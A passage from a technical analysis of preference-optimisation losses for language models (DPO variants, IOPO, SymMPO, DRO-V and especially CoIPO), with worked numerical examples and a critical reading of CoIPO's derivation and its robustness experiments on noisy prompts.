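The left side is the sum of two ordinary DPO margins, and the right side is the sum of two contrasts between prompts. IOPO therefore uses the same comparisons as DPO on the pairs "$y_1$ over $y_2$ after $x_1$" and "$y_2$ over $y_1$ after $x_2$", but it applies the logistic function to the sum of the margins instead of to each one. A large margin on one prompt can thus offset a negative margin on the other. If the margins are 5 and −3, IOPO's loss is 0.13 even though the policy has moved the wrong way on $x_2$, while the two DPO losses add up to 3.06.

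IOPO takes about twice as much memory as DPO, so Zhang and colleagues also suggest a version that needs less memory and keeps only $2a_{11}-a_{12}-a_{21}$. The terms for $x_1$ and $x_2$ no longer balance in this version, so β log(Z(x₁)/Z(x₂)) returns, which they do not mention. The average score fell by only about half a point with this version.

Two later methods for images also make the constants cancel. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, point out that mDPO and similar methods treat two different constants as equal. Their method, SymMPO, pairs each training image with a similar one, obtains a good answer for each, and uses each answer as the dispreferred answer for the other image. IOPO uses the same crossed arrangement, but SymMPO has a separate DPO loss for each image, so neither ranking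 can compensate for the other.

*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (Deng, Zou et al., 2026) puts both images into a single prompt and adds an instruction such as "respond based on the first image". The two answers in a training pair then share a prompt, so the constant cancels as in ordinary DPO. Users normally supply one image, so the method, called IC-VCO, also trains on single images and pulls those preferences towards the ones learned with two. The rejected images are edited copies that differ from the originals in one detail, because a model can reject an obviously different picture without checking the detail that matters.

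### Learning the constant

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, work with single answers that have a numerical score, such as a thumbs up or down from a user. There is no second answer to cancel the constant, so they train another network, V(x), to estimate β log Z(x). In reinforcement learning, a function like this, which gives the value of a situation before any action, is called a value function. Their method, DRO-V, minimises

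$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y)-V(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

They prove that the loss has only one minimum, the RLHF optimum together with V(x) = β log Z(x), if the training data can contain exactly the answers that the reference model can give. A wrong V can make the learned policy significantly worse. In the three-answer example, if the training answers come from the reference model and V is held at 0 instead of 0.41, the policy that minimises the loss gives "good" a probability of 0.45 instead of the correct 0.65.

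Learning V would not fully fix a contrast between prompts. If the data contain only one answer for each pair of prompts, V can fit the labels by itself while the policy stays at the reference model. For example, a gap of 1 between $V(x_1)$ and $V(x_2)$ predicts that people prefer $x_1$ 73% of the time. Labels for a second answer prevent this. If the reward gap between the prompts is 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad", no single gap in V fits both, so the policy has to account for the difference of 1, which is IOPO's crossed sum.

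### Whether the missing constant matters in practice

The table compares each method with DPO on one of its main tests.

| Method and model | Constant | Test | DPO | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDPO, Bunny 3B | Dropped | MMHalBench score | 2.28 | 2.96 |
| Relative Preference Optimization, Mistral-7B | Dropped | HH-RLHF win rate | 72.3% | 78.5% |
| IOPO, Qwen2-7B | Cancels | IFEval, instructions fully followed | 52.7% | 59.9% |
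| SymMPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Cancels | AMBER accuracy | 71.3% | 82.6% |
| IC-VCO, LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Cancels | Average of five image benchmarks | 60.3 | 62.8 |

Richemond and colleagues compared DRO-V with KTO, which also learns from single answers but assumes the same constant for every prompt in a batch. A judge model chose DRO-V's answers over KTO's 63.4% of the time with the smaller of two networks and 57.5% with the larger.

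Methods that drop the normalising constant and methods in which it cancels both beat DPO, so these results do not show how much the constant matters. SymMPO did better than mDPO on the same images, with 82.6% against 80.6% on AMBER, but it also had an extra answer for every image. On a test of detailed image descriptions, however, plain DPO beat both, with invented objects in 12.9% of its answers, compared with 19.9% for mDPO and 19.5% for SymMPO.

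Deng and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the constant directly by comparing ordinary DPO with a loss that contrasts only images. The image-only loss scored 1.97 points lower with synthetic rejected images and 0.56 lower with edited ones. They attribute the shortfall to the missing constant, but the two losses also compare different things, and the image-only loss never lowers the probability of a wrong answer to the original image. In the same study, mDPO, which adds an image contrast to DPO, scored 1.3 points higher than DPO on the synthetic data.

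Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with text. They trained on IOPO's data using either the prompt contrasts alone, which leave the constant out, or the answer contrasts alone, in which it cancels. Averaged over their eight measures, Qwen2-7B did 0.6 points worse with the prompt contrasts than with the answer contrasts, and Llama-3.1-8B did 0.1 points better. This is at most weak evidence that leaving out the constant harms performance.

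The clearest sign that ignoring the constant hurts performance comes from DRO-V, where using one value V for a whole batch instead of separate values reduced the win rate over the starting model from 76.6% to 72.1%. However, DRO-V fits numerical scores, so an error in V directly changes its target. In a prompt contrast, the label usually comes from a rule, such as always preferring the intact image, and the loss has no finite minimum with or without the constant. A fixed constant $c$ would then change only the weight of each pair's gradient, from σ(−m) to σ(−m − c), not its direction. With $c$ at 0.41, the weight at the start of training would be 0.40 instead of 0.50.

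This may be why the practice has continued. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also holds the answer fixed and varies the image. A loss that omits the normalising constant can still be a useful training signal, but DPO's guarantee of recovering the optimal policy for a reward no longer applies.

### Identifying the prompt from the answer

There is another way to interpret a prompt contrast, which needs no reward and no normalising constant. Suppose someone picks $x_1$ or $x_2$ with equal probability, gives it to the model and shows us only the answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the prompt was $x_1$ is

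$$P(x_1\mid y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x_1)}{\pi(y\mid x_1)+\pi(y\mid x_2)}=\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x_1)}{\pi(y\mid x_2)}\right)$$

If "Charles Darwin" has a probability of 0.684 after the question about *The Origin of Species* and 0.0001 after the train question, seeing this answer makes us 99.99% sure that the prompt was the book question. If 40 has a probability of 0.9 after both the train question and "What is 8 times 5?", the probability after seeing it is still 50% for each prompt.

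With β = 1, the prompt contrast measures how much more strongly the answer indicates its prompt under the trained model than under the reference model. A margin of 0 means that the odds in favour of $x_1$ are the same under both models, and a margin of 1 means that they are 2.7 times as high under the trained model. At other values of β, a margin of 1 multiplies these odds by exp(1/β).

This interpretation explains why mDPO can work despite the gap in its derivation. A model that ignores the image gives the answer the same probability whether it is given the original or the crop, so the answer does not help identify which one it was given. The model has to use the image to make the answer more informative about it.

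A response can, however, identify its prompt without answering it correctly. "The train's average speed is 54 miles per hour" identifies the train question as well as the right answer, 40, does. A contrast between prompts cannot teach the model that 40 is better than 54 unless the data include 40 as the answer, and even then it does not directly lower the probability of 54.

Short answers are a harder case because an answer like "yes" is correct for thousands of unrelated questions, so it can hardly identify any of them. Suppose the reference model says "yes" with 98% probability to both "Is Paris in France?" and "Is 7 a prime number?", and a training example prefers the Paris question for this answer. The probability of "yes" after the Paris question can rise by only two percentage points, so almost all of the improvement in the loss has to come from unlearning the correct answer to the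 other question. A margin of 1 requires the probability of "yes" to the question about 7 to fall below 14% at β = 0.5, and below 0.005% at β = 0.1.

If the data include the same two questions in the opposite order equally often, the two examples balance and the best margin is 0. This only works if the recorded answers use the same wording. If the recorded answer to the question about 7 is "Yes, it is", then the plain "yes" appears with that question only as a mismatch, and training lowers its probability there.

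Developers can reduce the damage by checking that the answer is wrong for the rejected prompt, as Zhang and colleagues do when they change the constraints. A misspelled prompt fails this check because it has the same right answer as the clean one. Using it as the rejected prompt would train the model to answer the two differently. Training for robustness to typos therefore needs both versions of the question about the train as preferred prompts, and a prompt for which 40 is the wrong answer as the rejected one.

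## The inverse DPO loss and what minimises it

Yang and colleagues' method, CoIPO (contrastive learning-based inverse direct preference optimisation), contrasts three prompts for the same answer: a clean prompt, a noisy copy of it, and a clean prompt for a different task. In their conference slides, they say the aim is to align the model's outputs under clean and noisy prompts. The loss they print does not reliably do this, and for one-token answers it does not contain the right answer.

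### Other methods with similar names

Inverse DPO keeps 40 as the answer for the speed of the train and ranks prompts. The name could also suggest DPO with the labels exchanged, but that would change the sign of the margin and train the model to prefer 54 to 40.

Unlike inverse DPO, *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reverses any constraint in the instruction that the preferred answer breaks, so that the answer satisfies all of them. When an instruction contains several constraints, even the better of two answers often breaks some. For example, if the instruction asks for fewer than 200 words and the preferred answer is longer, the method changes the instruction to ask for at least 200.

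This can widen the gap between two answers considerably. Suppose one answer meets constraints A, B, C and D out of six, and the other meets D, E and F. The scores are 4 and 3. After the researchers reverse E and F, the scores are 6 and 1. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m_\theta-\gamma g)\big]$$

where $m_\theta$ is the ordinary DPO margin on the rewritten instruction, $g$ is the number of constraints on which the answers differ, and γ is a constant. With their setting of γ = 0.05, the offset in the example is 0.25. Both answers share the rewritten prompt, so the normalising constant cancels as usual. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored 67.1 on SysBench and 69.2 on Multi-IF, two tests of following instructions over several turns, compared with 62.5 and 66.7 for DPO.

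The name *Inversion-DPO* belongs to a third idea, a post-training method for diffusion models by Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inversion-DPO*.

### The loss

Let $x$ be the clean prompt, $\bar{x}$ its noisy copy, $u$ the unrelated prompt and $y$ the correct answer to $x$. Yang and colleagues start from a general form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{invDPO}}=D(x\mid\bar{x},y)-D(u\mid\bar{x},y)$$

They describe $D$ as the probability of choosing a prompt, but minimising the expression would then favour the unrelated one. The signs make sense only if $D$ is a distance, and they do go on to use the KL divergence. Write $p_t^{x}$ for the model's distribution over the next token after prompt $x$ and the first $t-1$ tokens of the correct answer. The CoIPO loss is

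$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CoIPO}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t^{\bar{x}}\,\|\,p_t^{x}\big)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t^{\bar{x}}\,\|\,p_t^{u}\big)\Big]$$

The first divergence is small when the model responds similarly to the noisy and clean prompts, and the second is large when it responds differently to the noisy and unrelated prompts.

The training data come from 25 datasets in FLAN, a collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions, all with deterministic answers. In one example, the model has to say whether "How can I make my hair grow?" means the same as a question about growing and maintaining long hair. The noisy copy has "and 1+1=2" inserted in the middle, and the correct answer is "no". The loss works worst on one-word answers like this.

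Take the question "Is 7 a prime number?", with typos in the noisy copy, and suppose that the model can only say "yes" or "no". It says "yes" with probability 0.9 after the clean question, 0.6 after the noisy one and 0.5 after an unrelated question. The two divergences are

$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.9}+0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.1}=0.31,\qquad 0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.5}+0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.5}=0.02$$

and the loss is 0.29. Now suppose the model says "yes" with probability 0.1 after both versions of the question and 0.9 after the unrelated one. The first divergence is zero, the second is 1.76, and the loss is −1.76. The model is now wrong nine times out of ten on a question it used to get right, and its loss is much lower.

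### The log-probability version

Yang and colleagues also tested a simpler loss, which their ablation study calls InvDPO. The appendix describes it in words, as the difference in the answer's log-probability between "the two prompts", without naming the prompts. If they are the noisy and the unrelated one, the loss is

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid u)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid\bar{x})$$

This version does contain the correct answer, which is "yes" for the question about 7. The table compares the two losses for several sets of probabilities of "yes".

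| Behaviour | Noisy | Clean | Unrelated | CoIPO loss | Log-probability loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the clean question, unsure on the noisy one | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.29 | −0.18 |
| Right on both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.37 | −0.59 |
| Right on both, "yes" rare elsewhere | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.76 | −2.20 |
| Right on both, "yes" common elsewhere | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong on both, "yes" common elsewhere | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1.76 | 2.20 |

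The log-probability loss ranks the consistently wrong model last, while CoIPO's loss ranks it joint first. Both losses penalise a model for answering "yes" to the unrelated question, even when "yes" is also the right answer to that question.

### What DPO has and this loss lacks

CoIPO's loss leaves out four parts of DPO.

| Part of DPO | What it does in DPO | In CoIPO's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Shows how far each answer's probability has moved since training began | Absent. The loss compares the current model's distributions with one another |
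| β | Sets how strongly the policy is held to the reference model | Absent |
| Logistic function | Shrinks the gradient as the margin grows | Absent |
| Preference model | Links the labels to a reward | Absent. A rule always prefers the matching prompt |

The argument that DPO finds the same policy as RLHF does not apply to CoIPO's loss, because that loss has no reward and no choices to fit. The image contrast in mDPO is much closer to DPO, since it omits only the normalising constant.

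The log-probability version lacks the same four parts, and this affects what training changes most. Raising the probability of "yes" after the noisy question from 0.6 to 1 lowers that loss by 0.51. Cutting its probability after the unrelated question from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers it by 2.30, and so does every further tenfold cut. Once the model answers the noisy question well, training can lower the loss further almost only by making "yes" ever less likely after the unrelated question.

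### The missing label

Each of the two divergences in CoIPO's loss contains the entropy of the noisy distribution, and subtraction removes it. For a one-token answer, this leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CoIPO}}=\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid\bar{x})\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid u)}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The correct answer $y$ does not appear. Exchanging the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after all three prompts leaves the loss unchanged, which is why two opposite rows of the table both have a loss of −1.76.

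In longer answers, the loss still uses the label only as context. For "Charles Darwin", the second term of the sum compares the three distributions over what comes after "Charles". A model that almost never produces "Charles" is not penalised for that, because the loss has no term for the probability of "Charles" or of "Darwin". Counting an end-of-answer marker as part of the answer does not change this. For the answer "yes", the loss would then also compare the distributions over what comes after "yes", but it still would not favour "yes" itself.

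### Where training goes

The formula also shows what minimises the loss for each prompt when the other two distributions stay fixed.

The loss is linear in the noisy distribution, which enters only as a set of weights. It is lowest when all the weight is on the token with the highest ratio of probability after the clean prompt to probability after the unrelated prompt. In the first example, this ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for "yes" and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for "no", so the loss is lowest when the noisy probability of "yes" is 1. This is higher than the clean probability of 0.9, but overshooting does no harm in this example.

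It does harm when the unrelated prompt favours the same answer more strongly. Suppose the correct answer, "yes", has a probability of 0.9 after the clean question and 0.95 after the unrelated one. The ratio for "yes" is now 0.95, but the ratio for "no" is 0.1/0.05 = 2. The loss is −0.02 if the noisy distribution matches the clean one and −0.69 if the model always says "no" to the noisy question. Training would therefore make the model less robust, pushing it towards the wrong answer on the noisy prompt while it still answers the clean one correctly.

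As a function of the clean distribution, the loss is lowest when that distribution matches the noisy one, so a training step moves the clean prompt's answers towards the noisy prompt's answers. Training also moves the unrelated distribution away from the noisy one, which can lower the loss without limit, so the loss has no minimiser. For example, if the noisy and clean probabilities of "yes" are both 0.6, the loss is −3.5 when the unrelated probability of "yes" is one in a thousand and −7.6 when it is one in a million.

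If each prompt has its own logits, one gradient step of size 1 from the first example has these effects:

| Probability of "yes" | Noisy | Clean | Unrelated | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| After one step | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.45 | −0.28 |

The model gets better on the noisy question and worse on the clean one. Most developers would accept that tradeoff, but the outcome depends on how the model performs on each question at the start. Here is the same calculation for a model that is only moderately confident on the clean question and badly wrong on the noisy one.

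| Probability of "yes" | Noisy | Clean | Unrelated | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| After one step | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.69 | −0.58 |
| After two steps | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.88 | −1.55 |

After one step, the model prefers the wrong answer for both versions of the question, and further steps strengthen that preference. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so the three distributions would not move this independently. But nothing in the loss favours the clean answer over the noisy one.

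Freezing the clean distribution would not fix this by itself. With a frozen target, the first divergence alone would be lowest when the noisy distribution matches the clean one. But subtracting the second divergence removes the entropy term that creates this minimum, so the noisy distribution would again go to an extreme. Activation consistency training has a frozen clean target and subtracts nothing, so its loss is lowest when the activations on the two prompts match.

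### Signs of a supervised term

This analysis covers only the loss as printed in the CoIPO paper. The training runs may have used more than that loss, because the paper's appendix lists a "contrastive loss ratio" of 1000 and a temperature of 0.05, neither of which appears in any of the paper's equations.

Both values match those in Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, which introduced CoIN, the main method that CoIPO competes with. The learning rate, the batch size of 64 and the maximum length of 256 tokens match too. CoIN's loss has two parts. The first is cross-entropy, the ordinary supervised loss that raises the probability of the correct answer. The second is a contrastive term on the network's internal vectors:

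$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ctr}}=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,h_j^-)/\tau}}$$

$h$ is the vector for an instruction with its input and answer, $h^+$ is the vector for a paraphrase of that instruction with the same input and answer, and the $h_j^-$ are vectors for the same instruction with other inputs and answers. Similarity is the cosine between two vectors, and τ is the temperature. Yan and colleagues keep the cross-entropy to preserve the model's ability to generate text. They set the maximum weight of the contrastive term, λ, to 1000. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, which reimplements CoIN, calls this weight the "contrastive loss ratio", as do the CoIPO settings.

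So Yang and colleagues probably built CoIPO on CoIN's training setup, replacing the contrastive term and keeping the cross-entropy. Their accuracy gains also suggest this, since a loss without labels gives little reason to expect them. This is an inference from the settings, not the code, and Yang and colleagues never say that CoIPO's training includes a supervised term. The listed settings cover all their experiments, so the ratio and the temperature could belong only to the CoIN baseline.

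A supervised term would change the verdict on consistent error. Suppose training adds the cross-entropy on the clean and noisy questions to $w$ times the CoIPO loss:

| Behaviour | Total loss |
|---|---|
| Right on the clean question, unsure on the noisy one (0.6, 0.9, 0.5) | 0.62 + 0.29*w* |
| Right on both (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.21 − 1.76*w* |
| Wrong on both (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) | 4.61 − 1.76*w* |

A model that is right on both questions now has a lower loss than one that is wrong on both, at every weight $w$, because the label breaks the tie between these two mirror-image solutions. But the consistently wrong model still has a lower loss than the unsure one when $w$ is above about 1.9.

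The supervised term does not give the total loss a lower bound either. If the right answer to the unrelated question is "no", the model can keep pushing the probability of "yes" on that question toward zero without raising the supervised loss, and the total keeps falling without limit.

It is also unclear how CoIPO would use a ratio of 1000. Yan and colleagues' formula sets the weight on the contrastive term to the larger of λ and the ratio of the cross-entropy to the contrastive loss, but they call λ an upper bound, which requires the smaller. Suppose λ is 1000, the cross-entropy is 0.5 and the contrastive loss is 0.01. Taking the smaller value gives a weight of 50, so the contrastive term contributes 0.5, the same as the cross-entropy. Taking the larger gives a weight of 1000 and a contribution of 10.

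Neither rule works for a loss that can be negative. With a CoIPO loss of −1.76 and a cross-entropy of 0.5, taking the smaller value gives a weight of −0.28, which would reverse the direction of training. Taking the larger value gives a weight of 1000, which would make the supervised term negligible by comparison.

The temperature suggests a possible way out. If CoIPO puts its two divergences into CoIN's formula as negative similarities, the contrastive term becomes

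$$-\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CoIPO}}}{\tau}\right)$$

This is never negative, and its gradient approaches zero once the contrast is large, as DPO's does. With τ = 0.05 it would be 5.8 for the first example and almost zero for the consistently wrong model. The logistic function would therefore give the loss a lower bound, but only the supervised term could train the model towards the right answer.

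### The mutual-information argument

Yang and colleagues justify their loss with information theory. Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty about an outcome. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They want the clean prompt to be more informative about the answer $Y$ than the unrelated prompt is, for someone who has already seen the noisy prompt:

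$$\Delta I=I(Y;x\mid\bar{x})-I(Y;u\mid\bar{x})$$

Each term is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the noisy prompt minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing both prompts. The first part is the same in both terms and cancels, so

$$\Delta I=H(Y\mid u,\bar{x})-H(Y\mid x,\bar{x})$$

This step is correct, but the quantity describes the true answers and not the model, so training cannot change it. It is also zero when answers are deterministic. The misspelled question about 7 is still readable and has one right answer, so neither the clean version nor an unrelated question removes any uncertainty about the answer.

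The model comes in at the next step. Because the true distributions are unknown, Yang and colleagues replace each entropy with

$$\tilde{H}(Y\mid x)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\bar{x})}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

and treat the unrelated prompt in the same way. This makes two substitutions at once. The model now predicts the answer from one prompt instead of two, and the average runs over the model's own answers to the noisy prompt instead of the true answers. The second substitution is where the label disappears.

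The choice of which answers to average over can change the sign of the gain. In the first example, averaging over the true answer, which is always "yes", gives a gain of log 0.9 − log 0.5 = 0.59. Averaging over the model's answers to the noisy question, which are "no" 40% of the time, gives −0.29. For the consistently wrong model, the gain is −2.20 with the true answer and 1.76 with the model's own answers.

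The rest of the derivation is algebra and is exact for a one-token answer. The difference between the two substitutes equals the difference between the two KL divergences, which is the CoIPO loss with its sign reversed. Longer answers introduce another gap, because the KL divergence between two distributions over whole answers averages over prefixes the model would generate after the noisy prompt, while CoIPO computes its token divergences only along the correct answer.

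The conclusion that minimising the loss maximises the information gain therefore holds only for the substitute, not for the mutual information defined at the start. Keeping the true answers in the average would have led to a different loss, $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid u)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is the log-probability version with the clean prompt in place of the noisy one. This loss contains the right answer but not the noisy prompt, so it would need another term to train for robustness.

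### DPO as contrastive learning

*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, an anonymous paper from 2025, uses mutual information to explain DPO itself. It assumes that preferred answers come from one model and dispreferred answers from another. Training should then raise the mutual information between the policy and the first model and lower it between the policy and the second.

Mutual information is hard to compute, so the paper uses the Donsker-Varadhan lower bound:

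$$I(A;B)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{joint}}[T]-\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{independent}}\big[e^{T}\big]$$

$T$ can be any function that scores pairs of outcomes. The first average is over pairs that occur together, and the second is over pairs drawn independently. The paper replaces the independent draws with an even mixture of preferred and dispreferred answers. With one answer of each kind, the estimate becomes

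$$\log\frac{e^{T_w}}{e^{T_w}+e^{T_l}}=\log\sigma(T_w-T_l)$$

where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the scores of the preferred and dispreferred answers. This is the formula that developers already use to fit a reward model, with the score as the reward. Using a log-ratio of probabilities as the score is then supposed to give DPO.

That last step has a gap. The paper scores each answer by the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the model that supplied it. The DPO formula that follows uses the reference model's probability in both denominators and includes a factor β that was not in the scores. These are different functions unless the two supplying models' probabilities for their own answers have the same ratio as the reference model's probabilities for those answers.

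The estimate is also of little use for measuring mutual information. The logarithm of σ is always negative and mutual information never is, so with a single pair the bound holds trivially. The resemblance in form remains, because DPO, like other contrastive methods, trains a score to pick out the positive example from a positive and a negative one.

This resemblance does not support CoIPO. In the account of DPO, the data determine which answer is the positive example, so a person's judgement enters the loss through $T_w$ and $T_l$. But CoIPO's derivation averages over the model's own answers to the noisy prompt, whether or not they are correct.

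The anonymous paper also claims that DPO cannot properly update an answer whose probability is near zero, and attributes this to the Donsker-Varadhan bound. The claim is plausible for methods that sample answers from the policy, because they rarely sample such an answer. For recorded pairs, it conflicts with DPO's gradient, because when each answer's logit is trained separately, the first step changes the logits by the same amount however rare the two answers are.

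The paper's own method, mutual information optimisation (MIO), uses a different estimator. Write $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ for the policy's probability of the preferred and dispreferred answer divided by the reference model's. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MIO}}=\log\!\left(1+\frac{1}{\rho_w}\right)+\frac{1}{2}\log(1+\rho_w)+\frac{1}{2}\log(1+\rho_l)$$

Unlike DPO, this loss sets a target for the preferred answer's own probability. The terms in $\rho_w$ are lowest when $\rho_w = 2$, meaning the preferred answer is twice as likely as it was under the reference model. The term in $\rho_l$ falls as the dispreferred answer becomes rarer. In the earlier three-answer example, minimising the loss would raise "good" from 0.2 to 0.4 and push "bad" towards zero. The loss cannot fall below 0.95. The paper also analyses a version with β, where the target is $2^{1/\beta}$ times the reference probability,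 or 1,024 times at β = 0.1.

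## What the experiments with inverse DPO show

In tests by Yang and colleagues, models trained with CoIPO had higher average accuracy than every baseline, even though CoIPO's loss can in theory favour a model that is wrong in the same way on clean and noisy prompts. Most of the accuracy advantage is already present on clean prompts, so it is weak evidence of robustness to noise.

### Training data and benchmark

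Every training example from the 25 FLAN datasets has a clean prompt and a noisy copy made with one of four kinds of noise, chosen at random. DeepWordBug misspells words, and TextFooler swaps words for similar ones. CheckList inserts random strings of ten letters and digits, and StressTest inserts irrelevant phrases such as "and true is true".

Yang and colleagues trained Alpaca, a 2023 model built on LLaMA-7B, and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. They tested the models on NoisyPromptBench, their extension of an earlier benchmark. NoisyPromptBench has five classification tasks: whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether a passage answers a question (QNLI), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), and whether a text is positive or negative (SST-2). Each task has eight clean prompts. The test uses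 the same four kinds of noise as the training, so it does not measure how the models handle other kinds.

The two baselines are supervised fine-tuning on noisy prompts with the correct labels, and CoIN, which adds its contrastive term on the network's internal vectors to the supervised loss.

Training probably included all five tasks. The published example of a training pair comes from QQP, and all five tasks are among the 25 FLAN datasets that Yan and colleagues chose for CoIN, also because their answers are deterministic. A model trained on MRPC could identify the task from a pair of sentences and the permitted labels, without using the noisy instruction.

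For some noisy prompts, a model may be unable to give the expected answer by following the text as written. In one published example, word substitution turns "decide if its grammar is" into "decide if ses typist is", so the prompt no longer states what to judge. In another, a typo changes the permitted label "Acceptable" to "Acceptabe". A third adds the instruction "just reply OK". Even the clean prompts for QNLI offer mismatched labels, "entailment" and "not_equivalent".

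### Clean accuracy and the drop under noise

Accuracy under noise equals clean accuracy minus the drop that noise causes, so a method can improve it by raising clean accuracy or by reducing the drop. Yang and colleagues' averages don't show which of these happened, because they include clean prompts as one of five conditions. For example, the 63.9% they report for CoIPO on Alpaca combines 67.0% on clean prompts with an average of 63.1% on noisy ones.

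The table gives each model's clean accuracy, with the average drop over the four kinds of noise in brackets.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning | CoIN | CoIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 55.1 (10.6) | 57.3 (3.2) | 61.9 (4.1) | 67.0 (3.9) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.3 (3.8) | 77.9 (1.4) | 82.9 (1.8) | 83.9 (0.5) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.0 (3.2) | 80.2 (0.5) | 74.9 (3.8) | 85.0 (1.3) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.2 (4.7) | 84.2 (0.2) | 82.8 (1.3) | 85.4 (0.6) |

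From these figures we can split CoIPO's lead over fine-tuning on noisy prompts into its two parts, in percentage points.

| Model | Lead under noise | From higher clean accuracy | From a smaller drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 9.0 | 9.7 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.8 | 5.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.9 | 4.8 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.3 |

Noise lowers CoIPO's accuracy more than fine-tuning's on three of the four models, so none of CoIPO's lead over fine-tuning on those models comes from reduced sensitivity to noise. On the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, CoIPO's accuracy drops less, but most of its lead still comes from higher clean accuracy. CoIPO's accuracy drops less than CoIN's on all four models, and on Qwen2.5-7B this difference accounts for 1.3 points of its 2.2-point lead over CoIN.

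Yang and colleagues discount fine-tuned Alpaca's small drop in accuracy because its accuracy was low to begin with. This is fair, since it scored 41% on clean MRPC prompts, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, and so had little accuracy to lose. But the objection does not apply to the larger Qwen models. Fine-tuning the 72-billion-parameter model left clean accuracy at 84.2% and cut the drop from 4.7 points to 0.2. This gain was almost purely in robustness, and it came from ordinary supervised training on noisy prompts.

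Differences of less than a point are also uncertain. The settings list 300 test questions per task, or 1,500 in all. For an average accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about 1 point if a question's eight prompts succeed or fail together, and about 0.4 points if they are independent. Comparing methods on the same questions reduces the error somewhat. The settings also list only one random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Individual scores can change by several points. For example, misspelling the QNLI prompts raised fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 72.0% to 76.8%.

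Yang and colleagues also measure robustness with a "decoding radius", the largest number of character edits at which accuracy stays above a chosen level. On MNLI it was larger for CoIPO than for the untrained model, but like their averages, it depends on a model's starting accuracy as well as its sensitivity to noise. Suppose two models each lose 1 point of accuracy per edit, one starting from 60% and the other from 50%. The first falls to 45% after 15 edits and the second after 5, so with the level set at 45% the first has the larger radius, although both are equally sensitive to noise.

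### Baselines that fall below the untrained model

On Alpaca, fine-tuning with correct labels lowered clean accuracy from 62% to 41% on MRPC and from 53% to 47% on QNLI, even though it should help on tasks that the training data cover. After CoIN training, Qwen2.5-14B was 5 points less accurate than before, and 8 points less accurate than the 7-billion-parameter model trained the same way.

Yan and colleagues got much better results from both baselines with the same Alpaca model. Averaged over MRPC and QQP, fine-tuning scored 63.0% and CoIN 68.5% in their tests, compared with 46.8% and 50.2% in Yang and colleagues' tests. CoIPO averaged 60.7% on these two tasks. The two studies used different prompts, and NoisyPromptBench applies character and word noise four to eight times per prompt, so it may be harder. Still, CoIPO's lead on Alpaca is hard to interpret when the baselines are this weak.

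CoIN also reduced sensitivity when Yan and colleagues trained only on paraphrases and tested on unseen kinds of noise. Noise lowered average accuracy by 3.6 points after fine-tuning and by 2.3 after CoIN. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the drop was larger after CoIN than after fine-tuning for every model, perhaps because their fine-tuning baseline had been trained on the same noise.

The learning rate may be part of the problem. Yang and colleagues list one rate, 0.0001, for all their experiments. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, tried six rates for each method and model. For Qwen3-8B, they chose 0.00001 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.00005 for CoIN. A shared rate can therefore suit one method better than another, though these values may not be right for Qwen2.5 because Sadrieh and Štefánik used different data and a different batch size.

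### What the ablation isolates

The ablation study compares CoIPO with simpler methods on the two 7-billion-parameter models. Its averages include clean prompts, with the drop again in brackets.
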